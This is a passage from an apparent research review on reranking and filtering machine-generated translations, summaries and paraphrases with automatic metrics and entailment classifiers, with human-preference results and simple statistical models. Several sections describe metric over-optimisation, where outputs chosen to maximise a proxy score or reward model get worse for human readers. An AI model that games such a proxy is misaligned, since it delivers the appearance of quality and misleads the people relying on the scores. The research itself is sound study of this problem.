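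BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, had already fallen from 36.0 to 29.8 for large-model German when COMET-QE chose the translations. But it also fell, to 34.3, when the weighted sum chose them, and those translations were at least as good as beam search's. A drop in BLEU is a reason to have people judge the translations, but it is weak evidence by itself.

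It is hard to tell why the weighted sum did better than COMET-QE alone, because the two differ in several ways. The weighted sum adds other estimates, includes the model's own probability, and uses weights chosen with the help of human translations. A single metric can be enough, since the minimum Bayes risk method relied on COMET alone and raised ratings on both small models. Scoring a draft by its agreement with other drafts may give some protection that scoring it directly against the source does not.

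### Scores that need no reference

COMET-QE uses only the source and the output, like an entailment classifier that checks a summary against its article. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that any such metric is equivalent to a text generator. For each source, some output gets the highest score, and a developer can search for it when the system is in use, without a human-written text. The output found this way reflects the metric's mistakes about quality, and a better output gets a lower score because it is different.

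One example uses Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. The German source sentence says a man isn't ill and only has a bad hangover. *Kater* means both "hangover" and "tomcat", and the translation with the best Prism-src score says he has a powerful cat. It scores −0.4, while the correct human translation scores −1.6.

Deutsch and colleagues also reranked German–English translations by COMET-QE. The result scored 0.478, 38% above the best competition system in their comparison (0.347). Across their tests, outputs chosen to maximise a reference-free score were often average or worse by reference-based metrics. They had no human ratings of these outputs, because a fair comparison would have meant paying people to judge all the competing systems again. Fernandes and colleagues did have human ratings of translation quality, which showed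 a similar pattern.

They advise treating such scores as diagnostic tools, not as targets. They recommend human references wherever references make sense, but concede that faithfulness to a source cannot be measured with references, so a check of whether the source supports the text will still have this weakness.

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, deliberately searched for bad translations that metrics score highly. Their program starts with 40 translations of a sentence. In each of 300 rounds, it splices pairs together, swaps, deletes and inserts words, and keeps the versions with the best scores. It found bad translations with high scores when it maximised a single metric. On 150 Czech–English sentences, the problem began to appear when the original 40 translations were only reranked. Choosing by COMET-QE raised that score from 0.244 to 0.384 but lowered BLEU from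 30.1 to 29.5. Choosing by the sum of COMET, COMET-QE and BLEU raised every metric tested, including several that were not used to choose. Jon and Bojar used no human raters in these tests, so the evidence that the summed score chooses better translations comes only from automatic metrics.

### Word overlap against a model of preference

If the trouble is that a metric measures something other than what people want, a score fitted to their choices ought to do better. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people two summaries of a post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model $r$ on the answers. Training minimises

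$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the post and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. The model thus learns to give the summary that people chose the higher number.

They then ran best-of-*n* with increasing *n*, up to 2,048 summaries per post, choosing summaries by either ROUGE, which measures word overlap, or one of several versions of the reward model. People judged how good the chosen summaries were. With ROUGE, the share of summaries that people preferred peaked early. With every version of the reward model, it peaked later and at a substantially higher level.

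ROUGE should have had an advantage, since it compares candidates with a summary that a person wrote for the same post. It still lost, which suggests that resemblance to a particular human summary is a poor guide to quality once the candidates are decent. ROUGE agreed with human preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model with ordinary training. On pairs from models trained with human feedback, which wrote better summaries, its agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance, while the reward models still agreed 62% of the time.

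Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) had earlier found the same fault in ROUGE. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, they compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. ROUGE ranks whole systems reasonably well, but it hardly identifies which individual summaries people like. They also trained summarisers on a reward learned from the ratings, and people rated their summaries significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

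A preference model can also learn a good deal about accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in reference summaries, the kind of error that the entailment classifiers missed in "The doctor paid the actor". Their larger reward model scored the original above the reversed version in 97.2% of cases.

However, the reward model had its own bias towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4% of the time. Fitting a score to human preferences also delays over-optimisation rather than preventing it. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser hard against an early version of the reward model, people eventually liked the summaries less as the predicted preference rose.

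### Checking with a second metric

The obvious precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) is typical. It selects translations with CometKiwi, a reference-free quality estimate, and evaluates them with five reference-based metrics, adding human ratings for English–Japanese. But one of the five, XCOMET, comes from the same family of models as CometKiwi, and related metrics share errors.

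Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They used a model to generate 20 English–Chinese translations of each sentence and chose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET. COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4. According to a published conversion table, a gain of that size would mean people favour the new system more than nine times in ten. But BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, and BLEURT, another metric trained on human ratings, fell slightly.

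They compared changes in COMET for individual sentences with changes in chrF, which counts shared character sequences. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. For two translation models that had not used COMET for selection, the changes in the two metrics corresponded much more closely. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same direction, but less. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

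Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, selected Chinese–English translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting and evaluating with the same judge is therefore still unsafe when the judge is a prompted language model instead of an entailment classifier.

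Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the selecting metric's scores with a regression model. The model is trained on outputs from systems that did not use that metric, to predict its score from the scores of other metrics. Its prediction for the selected text is the corrected score. In tests against human judgments of translations, the corrected scores ranked both systems and individual translations more accurately than the leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction works only if some of the other metrics are reasonably free of the same bias.

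*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that a second metric can mislead. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 translations of each sentence. Choosing among them with MetricX, where a lower score is better, cut the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score from XCOMET, a metric from a different family that was not used in the choice, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, and a developer would reasonably have taken this as confirmation that the translations were better.

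Kovacs and colleagues then had people mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, from English–German to English–Hausa. The same rater marked every version of a passage, so a strict rater could not disadvantage one method. Using a single metric to choose among 128 drafts did no better than greedy decoding, which produces one draft by taking the most likely token at each step. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the single metrics favoured fluent but inaccurate translations.

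Kovacs and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people did prefer translations chosen this way. The results may disagree because the generators differ in strength. In the ratings from Fernandes and colleagues, minimum Bayes risk decoding helped the two small models significantly and the two large ones hardly at all, and Gemini is far stronger than any of these. But the metrics and languages also differ, so this explanation is a guess.

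### Combining scores

The best case for selection in the same experiment comes from combining metrics. Kovacs and colleagues had each metric in a group rank the 128 translations, then chose the translation with the best average rank. Using ranks lets metrics with different scales count equally, and a translation that one metric overrates because of a quirk gains little if the others rank it low.

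The best group of metrics included both learned ones and simple counts of overlapping words and characters. People found significantly fewer or less serious errors in the translations it chose than in those from greedy decoding (p < 0.001). The test used 400 passages in each of six language pairs, making it much larger than the summary experiments, and it shows that selecting by automatic scores can improve text as judged by careful human readers. However, these readers counted errors rather than choosing the translation they preferred.

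For summaries, the closest equivalent is ConSUM, which Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, built almost entirely from entailment classifiers. It scores a candidate in two ways:

- **Consistency** with the article comes from FENICE or FIZZ. Both split the summary into separate claims and check each claim against the article with an entailment classifier.
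- **Consensus** is minimum Bayes risk decoding. An entailment classifier compares the candidate with 64 other summaries of the article by the same model, and the score is the average probability of entailment minus that of contradiction.

After rescaling both to the same spread, ConSUM adds them up with weight $w$ on consensus:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot \text{consensus} + (1 - w)\cdot \text{consistency}$$

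Soetedjo and colleagues settled on $w = 0.75$ and 16 candidates. Consensus is meant to catch invented details that get past the check against the article, since they are unlikely to turn up in most of the other summaries. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, for example because it learned a false fact in training.

For the human study, three crowdworkers per article rated summaries of 50 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 1 to 5. All the machine summaries came from BART.

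| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without reranking | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 | 4.56 |
| Consensus only | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| Consensus and FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.63 |
| Consensus and FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 | 4.48 |
| Human-written summary | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 | 3.92 |

The FENICE version scored best, by 0.07 points on average. The FIZZ version, built on the same principle, scored 0.08 below plain BART. Soetedjo and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings, and differences this small could easily be noise. Plain BART's factuality rating of 4.79 also left almost no room to improve.

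The automatic gains were much larger for summaries drawn by random sampling, which start out worse. Choosing among these with consensus and FENICE raised the score on FIZZ, a metric not used in the selection, from 39.4 to 52.4 on CNN and *Daily Mail* and from 16.9 to 27.8 on XSum. In the human study's beam search setting, the same method lowered the FIZZ score from 68.4 to 65.9, averaged over three summarisers. The study did not test whether people would prefer the summaries chosen from random samples, where the FIZZ gains were large.

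The crowdworkers also ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst, with ties allowed, which measures preference directly. The FENICE version and consensus alone had the best average ranks, and plain BART ranked about level with the FIZZ version. Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that people consistently preferred ConSUM's summaries, but the rankings don't support that claim because only one of its two versions was among the best ranked.

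The paper reports strong agreement among the workers, a rank correlation of 0.70, but calculates it from only the best-matching pair of the three workers for each article. Three people ranking five summaries at random would reach about 0.35 by that method.

The human-written summaries received low marks, which is a problem for ROUGE and every other metric that rewards similarity to them. On this dataset, a reranker that always picked the candidate most like the reference would move the output closer to the text these readers liked least.

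The study left out rerankers that use consistency alone, which are most like the entailment rerankers in earlier experiments. It therefore can't show whether adding consensus made the summaries better for readers than checking them against the article alone would have.

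## Rewrites and training examples kept only when entailment holds

For some tasks, entailment is itself the goal. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original, and a training example shouldn't teach a model to invent facts. Entailment filters have usually helped with these tasks, though mostly by modest amounts. Few of the experiments measured whether people prefer the results.

### Entailment in both directions

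A paraphrase should neither lose nor add information. Developers test this by running the classifier twice, swapping the premise and hypothesis the second time, and requiring entailment both times. Here are three rewrites of "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library on Harbour Street."

| Rewrite | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|
| "On Tuesday the council voted to shut the Harbour Street library." | yes | yes |
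| "The council voted to close a library." | yes | no |
| "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library on Harbour Street to save money." | no | yes |

The one-way check used for summaries would accept the second rewrite, which drops the day and the street, but the two-way check accepts only the first. The two-way check would also accept an exact copy, so a developer who wants new wording needs a separate measure of how much the wording has changed. Classifiers also sometimes change their label when only the wording changes, so requiring two checks makes it more likely that a good rewrite is wrongly rejected.

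Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022), in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, built a system that writes any of the three kinds of rewrite on request. Their two-way classifier agreed with hand labels on 78% of 50 sentence pairs. They also used the classifier in a reranker, which drew 20 rewrites of each sentence and chose one by a weighted sum of scores for the probability of the requested relation, similarity in meaning, and difference in wording. The classifier labelled 66.9% of the chosen rewrites as having the requested relation, but when Sancheti and colleagues labelled 25 of them by hand, only seven (28%) had it. That sample is small, but the true figure is very unlikely to be near 67%.

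Training a generator on the classifier's score alone raised the score to 96.8%, compared with 81.6% for the reference paraphrases. Given a sentence about a shirtless man escorting a horse and carriage along a road, the generator produced "a shirtless man escorts it." The original entails this output, but the output omits most of the original's content.

### A gate for rewritten claims

Programs that check facts in conversations have trouble with sentences such as "He recorded it in 1956." A search for evidence works better if the sentence names Elvis Presley and the song, but naming the wrong person changes the claim. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, rewrite such claims by restoring punctuation and capitals and replacing pronouns with names from earlier in the conversation. They use the rewrite only if it passes a consistency check, and otherwise keep the original claim.

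Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $R_0$ the original claim and $R$ the rewrite. The gate computes:

$$e = \min\{P_{\text{ent}}(C{+}R_0 \Rightarrow R),\; P_{\text{ent}}(R \Rightarrow C{+}R_0)\}$$

$$c = \max\{P_{\text{con}}(C{+}R_0 \Rightarrow R),\; P_{\text{con}}(R \Rightarrow C{+}R_0)\}$$

$$s = 0.4\,e + 0.2\,\text{sim}(R_0, R) + 0.4\,(1 - c)$$

$P_{\text{ent}}$ and $P_{\text{con}}$ are the classifier's probabilities of entailment and contradiction, and sim is a separate model's score for how similar the two claims are. The rewrite passes if $s$ reaches a threshold. Park and Zubiaga used validation data to set this threshold at 0.5 for retrieving evidence and 0.7 for judging the claim.

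This is looser than strict two-way entailment. A rewrite with no entailment can still score 0.6, enough to meet the retrieval threshold, if it closely resembles the original and contradicts nothing. A strict test would hardly be workable because, in the second direction, a single sentence would have to entail both the whole conversation and the original claim.

The next table compares the original claims, the rewrites, and the gated mixture of the two. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information.

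| Claim used | Correct evidence found in the first 180 passages | Macro-F1 with correct evidence supplied | Macro-F1 with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.89% | 61.09 | 22.60 |
| Always the rewrite | 76.54% | 61.85 | 20.73 |
| Rewrite if it passes the gate | 76.53% | 62.93 | 23.22 |

Rewriting improved retrieval by almost three points, with or without the gate. The gate had more effect on the verdicts. With correct evidence supplied, it more than doubled the gain from rewriting, mostly because the program correctly labelled more supported claims. With retrieved evidence, rewriting every claim made the verdicts worse by 1.9 points, while rewriting with the gate improved them by 0.6. That improvement means little in practice, since the full system's accuracy was about 35%, close to random guessing among three verdicts.

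Park and Zubiaga also had a language model do all the rewriting in one step. With correct evidence supplied, these rewrites lowered macro-F1 to 56.93. The gate accepted only 0.92% of them, yet accuracy was still 0.44 points lower than with the original claims. Since the other 99% of claims were unchanged, the accepted rewrites must have caused a net loss of correct verdicts equal to nearly half their number.

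### Filtering paraphrases for training

Developers also use two-way entailment to clean paraphrase collections before training on them. Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, trained a small Vietnamese model to reword a sentence a little or a lot, as requested. The filter required an entailment probability of at least 0.80 in both directions and kept 205,892 of 296,081 examples. Among pairs that failed in both directions, the classifier was wrong about half the time, so the filter also rejected some good examples.

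Nguyen counted a heavily reworded output as a success if it changed enough and a second entailment classifier judged the meaning unchanged. The success rate was 54% after training on unfiltered pairs and 71% after training on filtered ones. The share of outputs that kept their meaning rose only from 86% to 89%, so most of the gain probably came from more extensive rewording. The entailment filter may not account for all of that extra rewording, because the filtered version also left out pairs with moderate change, which makes the difference between "a little" and "a lot" easier to learn.

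The second classifier often failed to catch questions that had been rewritten as statements. Models trained on an older collection with almost no questions turned 16% to 26% of input questions into statements, and between 60% and 68% of these statements passed the two-way check. For example, a question about what restrictions a person faces on becoming monarch was "paraphrased" as a statement that a monarch's power is restricted. A question asserts nothing, so entailment is not really defined for it, but the classifier returns a probability anyway. Checking that a rewritten question is still a question would catch most of these errors. Nguyen did not have people compare the models' outputs.

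Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking*, reranked paraphrases instead of filtering them. Their program uses short written descriptions of each item to track what a user wants from a booking service, and it made more mistakes when someone reworded those descriptions. They generated 500 paraphrases of each description, grouped them by how many words had changed, and kept the one with the highest entailment score from each group. Training on five extra versions of the descriptions raised accuracy on reworded ones from 56.5% to 63.9%. Training on the same amount of text that had been translated into another language and back, without entailment ranking, raised it to 61.0%.

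Some of the selected paraphrases were clearly wrong. For example, "Average review rating of the doctor" became "The rating is average, so it's not perfect." Coca and colleagues suggest that such errors may have helped by keeping the model from relying on the exact wording of the descriptions. The machine paraphrases had higher entailment scores (94 to 99) than human ones (87 to 90), partly because people used background knowledge and did not strictly preserve the original meaning.

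### Sixty statements checked by people

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, used a filter to prepare an experiment on whether language models prefer to cite English sources. They needed statements whose citations were known to be right, so they had OpenAI's o3 write cited reports and passed each statement through two checks:

1. Three language models each picked the document that best supported the statement. At least two had to pick the cited one.
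2. An entailment classifier had to find that the cited document entailed the statement.

Six annotators then rated from 1 to 5 how well the cited documents supported 60 statements. The 30 statements that had passed both checks averaged 4.15, and the 30 that had failed at least one averaged 2.49. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.559, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

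The gap of 1.66 points is good evidence that the two checks together separate better-supported statements from worse ones. The entailment classifier's contribution is unclear. The language models kept 90.4% of the statements and the classifier 96.1%. If the classifier saw only what the language models had kept, the language models made nearly three quarters of all rejections. They also answered a comparative question, so a statement could fail because another document supported it better. This may be one reason the failing statements still averaged close to the middle of the scale.

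### Cleaning the training data

News headlines are well suited to filtering training examples. Around 2020, models were usually trained to write a headline from an article's opening, but headlines often draw on later paragraphs. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, asked three people to judge 1,000 pairs from an English collection and 1,000 from a Japanese one. The opening entailed the headline in 70.3% of the English pairs and 61.4% of the Japanese ones. With the full article as premise, the figures were 92.8% and 94.2%. Most of the headlines were therefore accurate, but a model trained only on openings would learn to invent details, as with Roit and colleagues' BBC articles. One such model, given an August article that mentioned a tax credit expiring "this fall", put "in november" in the headline.

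Matsumaru and colleagues trained entailment classifiers on labelled headlines and used them to remove training pairs in which the article didn't support the headline. This left 71% of the English data and 49% of the Japanese. To replace the removed pairs, they used self-training. The model wrote new headlines for the articles in those pairs, and they added the new pairs to the training data.

| Training data | English: ROUGE-1 | English: truthful | Japanese: ROUGE-1 | Japanese: truthful |
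|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 35.80 | 77.1% | 48.08 | 89.9% |
| Filtered | 35.24 | – | 46.08 | – |
| Filtered, with self-training | 35.85 | 85.3% | 45.62 | 92.7% |

Filtering lowered ROUGE in both languages. Self-training recovered the loss in English but lowered the score further in Japanese. The original headlines contain details that the filter is meant to discourage, so a lower ROUGE score isn't necessarily a bad sign.

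The truthfulness figures come from one person who judged 109 headlines per system in each language. The gains were nine more truthful headlines in English and three more in Japanese, so chance could explain either one. They reflect filtering and self-training combined, because nobody judged the output of the model trained on filtered pairs alone.

There is firmer evidence from descriptions of charts. Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, removed individual sentences from the training summaries when the chart's data did not entail them. They judged the filtering correct for only 69 of 100 summaries. Even so, it had a clear effect on the trained model when five people rated each of 50 summaries per system:

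| Measure | Unfiltered training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Values come from the chart | 56% | 76% |
| Contains outside information | 38% | 17% |
| Informativeness (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.96 |

The first two changes are large. None of the other three was significant, but the p-value reported for informativeness (0.914) looks wrong, because that rating changed the most of the three. A small loss would be unsurprising, since the filter only deletes sentences. After filtering, 28% of the model's summaries were one sentence long.

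Filtering can also remove more data than a developer can spare. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, applied an entailment classifier to BBC summaries in 45 languages. It accepted 69% of the Japanese examples but only 28% of the Punjabi ones, and left 557 examples in Scottish Gaelic. Some rejections are probably errors, since the classifier was trained on only 15 of the languages. Aharoni and colleagues also tried keeping every example and labelling it as entailed or not, as Rashkin and colleagues had done for dialogue.

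### A filter trained on what people accept

These experiments measured meaning, support or performance on a later task, and the filters often improved the results. None of the experiments asked people to choose between filtered and unfiltered text. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring preference, but its filter was trained on human judgments instead of entailment labels.

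GPT-3 wrote five explanations of why a given answer was correct, either for a common-sense question or for a pair from SNLI. Three crowdworkers marked each explanation as acceptable or not, and a three-billion-parameter model learned to predict their judgments. The workers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 for the common-sense questions and 0.39 for SNLI), so for testing, Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three accepted it.

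| How one of the five is chosen | Common-sense questions | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The full filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by seven or eight points. A version given only the explanation did worse than those probabilities, so the full filter had learned something about how an explanation relates to its question, beyond whether the explanation reads well.

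Workers also compared human-written explanations with GPT-3's, first with its default output and later with the explanations that the filter chose. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3's win rate against the better of two human-written sets rose from 51% to 75%. On SNLI it barely rose, from 46% to 47%, perhaps because the filter changed the choice in only 36% of cases. The large gain on the common-sense questions is weak evidence of a change in preference, because workers in the later comparison showed almost no agreement (an alpha of 0.05).

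The filter was trained on acceptability, and people tended to prefer the explanations it chose. When it replaced GPT-3's default explanation, raters found that its choice more often added new information and supported the answer. For the common-sense questions, however, they rated its choices as significantly less factual.

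## Why a higher score can leave preference unchanged

A filter can affect preference only where it changes the text and readers notice the change. Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter changed the text for only a minority of the SNLI pairs. The expected effect of an entailment filter is therefore small even when the classifier works well, and most experiments have been too small to detect it. Selection can also remove things that readers like, and with many candidates it starts to favour texts that the classifier wrongly scores highly.

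### The effect of a filter on support

Suppose that a share $s$ of a language model's outputs are supported, and that the classifier accepts a supported output with probability $t$ and an unsupported one with probability $f$. Each draw then has a chance $st$ of being supported and accepted, and a chance $(1-s)f$ of being unsupported and accepted. Resampling until an output passes gives:

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{st}{st+(1-s)f} \qquad\qquad \text{mean number of draws} = \frac{1}{st+(1-s)f}$$

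If $s = 0.8$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, then of every 100 draws, 72 are supported and pass, 8 are unsupported and pass, and 20 fail. So 72 of the 80 accepted outputs, or 90%, are supported, and each accepted output takes 1.25 draws on average.

The filter multiplies the odds of support by $t/f$, which here raises them from 4:1 to 9:1. More attempts do not raise the odds further, because every draw comes from the same generator and faces the same classifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about computer programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and no amount of computing lowers the chance that an accepted program is wrong. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

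The formula also assumes that $s$ is the same for every prompt. At the other extreme, a model might always succeed on 80% of prompts and always fail on the other 20%. Resampling would then leave the supported share at 80%, because an unsupported output would eventually pass on each failing prompt. Real generators are somewhere in between, so 90% is the best case. Stroebl and colleagues found that problems needing more attempts tended to be harder and more prone to false acceptance. When they penalized each wrong program, the best limit on attempts was often below ten.

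### From support to win rate

Now suppose that a reader compares an unfiltered output with a filtered one and cares only about support. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the unsupported shares before and after filtering. The filtered text is better with probability $u_0(1-u_1)$ and worse with probability $u_1(1-u_0)$, a difference of $u_0-u_1$. If the reader notices a difference in support with probability $d$ and otherwise has no preference, then:

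$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d\,(u_0-u_1)}{2}$$

In the example, $u_0$ is 0.2 and $u_1$ is 0.1. The win rate is 55% if readers always notice and 52.5% if they notice half the time.

The next table applies the formulas to a perfect classifier and two checkers tested on LLM-AggreFact, again with 80% of outputs supported at the start. The checkers' acceptance rates are for single claims, so the table treats each output as one claim.

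| Classifier | Accepts supported | Accepts unsupported | Supported after filtering | Mean draws | Win rate, always noticed | Win rate, noticed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 40% | 90.0% | 1.25 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Reader A | 89.1% | 33.4% | 91.4% | 1.28 | 55.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.4% | 14.1% | 95.4% | 1.62 | 57.7% | 53.9% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.25 | 60.0% | 55.0% |

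Even the perfect classifier reaches only 60%, because most of the unfiltered outputs were already supported. If 95% of the generator's outputs were supported, the perfect classifier would reach only 52.5%.

### How many comparisons it takes

If readers must pick one of the two texts, the number of comparisons needed to detect a win rate of $0.5+\delta$ is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

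The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the 0.25 is the variance of a single choice when the odds are near even. For a win rate of 52.5%, $\delta$ is 0.025 and $n$ is about 3,100. An experiment with 100 forced choices would detect this effect about 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-positive rate. It could reliably detect only win rates of about 64% or higher. A study of that size could therefore report "no difference" even if the filter halves the unsupported share.

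An experimenter can detect the effect with far fewer reader choices by showing only the outputs that the filter replaced. In the example, 80% of first drafts pass, so if both systems start from the same first draft, 80% of pairs are identical and the whole effect comes from the other 20%. Of the rejected drafts, 60% are unsupported, against 10% of their replacements, so readers who notice unsupported text half the time prefer the replacement in $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.6-0.1)/2 = 62.5\%$ of pairs. Detecting that preference takes about 125 choices. Collecting 125 replacements takes about 625 prompts, but the extra prompts require only computing time. Multiplying the 12.5-point lead by the share replaced gives the effect on all outputs, which is again 2.5 points.

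Allowing ties also reduces the number of comparisons needed. If readers declared a tie whenever they noticed no difference in support, about 400 comparisons over all pairs would be enough. But drafts usually differ in other ways too, and readers often prefer one for reasons unrelated to support. Those preferences vary from person to person. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts rejudge 100 of their pairs, the experts agreed with the original user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

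### What readers notice

The value of $d$ is probably low for most unsupported statements. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request (which for a summary includes misreporting the article) had much less weight.

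One reason is that crowdworkers missed many of these errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write more assertively or more cautiously, then checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though this could mean that better answers come across as more assertive. An unsupported sentence in a confident tone may therefore do very little to lower a text's quality rating.

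Readers rarely open sources, even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to assess answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

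Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but their click rate allows a rough one. If readers noticed an unsupported statement only by opening the source, and opened it 12% of the time, the win rate in the example would be 50.6%. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 54,000 forced choices over all pairs, or about 2,200 over only the replaced ones.

Helping people check doesn't necessarily raise $d$. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people verifying AI-extracted data: the full source, retrieved passages, and explanations written by a language model. Participants who used the explanations could assess the data quickly, but they relied too much on the AI and were less likely to detect its errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this was worse for complex answers.

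Readers don't need a source to see that a story repeats or contradicts itself. This may be why Mersinias and Mahowald's neutral rule raised ratings, while better-supported citations did not.

### What the filter takes away

The win-rate formula assumes that filtering changes nothing except support. Suppose instead that the filtered text lacks a detail readers wanted in one pair in twenty, and that they would otherwise have had no preference in those pairs. Each of these pairs goes from half a win to a loss. This lowers the win rate by 2.5 points, which cancels the gain in the example where readers notice half the time.

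A filter can cause such losses even if every text is fully supported. If it requires every claim to pass and wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims at random, a text with two claims passes 81% of the time and a text with eight claims passes 43%. If the generator writes both kinds equally often, 65% of the accepted texts are the short ones. Verbatim copying can also cause this problem, since it satisfies the classifier but doesn't address what the reader asked.

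Researchers comparing scientific answers value extra content. In the larger dataset that Hou and colleagues analysed, an increase of one standard deviation in content that the other answer lacked raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 4.2 points, a larger effect than that of either the number or the diversity of citations. But Miroyan and colleagues found that the advantage of longer answers was less than half as large for lookups of a single fact as for all questions.

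Filters that sometimes return nothing incur a bigger penalty, given how much refusals lowered the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected. In the extreme case where a model always fails on 20% of prompts, returning "I don't know" after one rejection would make 90% of the remaining answers supported. But 20% of users would get no answer, and 40% of those refusals would replace a supported answer.

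### The top of a long list

A reranker picks the highest-scoring candidate, and some high scores are mistakes. Suppose 5% of candidates are unsupported but score near the top. A pool of five contains at least one of them with probability $1-0.95^5$, or 23%, and a pool of 100 with probability over 99%. This may partly explain why reranking 100 candidates raised the error rate from 26% to 29% in Falke and colleagues' test.

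A pool can contain such a candidate without the reranker choosing it. The outcome depends on how many of the very highest-scoring candidates are supported. Suppose that support varies with the score like this:

- In the lower half by score, 70% of candidates are supported.
- From there up to the top 5%, 95% are supported.
- In the top 5%, where the classifier's worst mistakes collect, 60% are supported.

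The best of $n$ candidates comes from the lower half with probability $0.5^n$ and from the top 5% with probability $1-0.95^n$. The results are:

| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen text is supported | 81% | 85% | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The average score rises with each increase in the number of candidates, but the share of supported outputs peaks at four candidates and then falls. In this invented case, a filter that accepts any output scoring in the upper half does better than any reranker, with 91.5% of its outputs supported at an average of two draws. The filter also accepts the unsupported outputs that the classifier scores highest, but it doesn't favor them over other outputs that pass. Combining several metrics, as in the translation experiments, reduces this problem for rerankers.

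### The theory of over-optimisation

This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it in detail for language models. They studied how true quality changes as selection by a proxy metric gets stronger. Human judgments would have cost too much, partly because the effects are small, so they used a large reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. They had it label pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and used the proxies to choose outputs.

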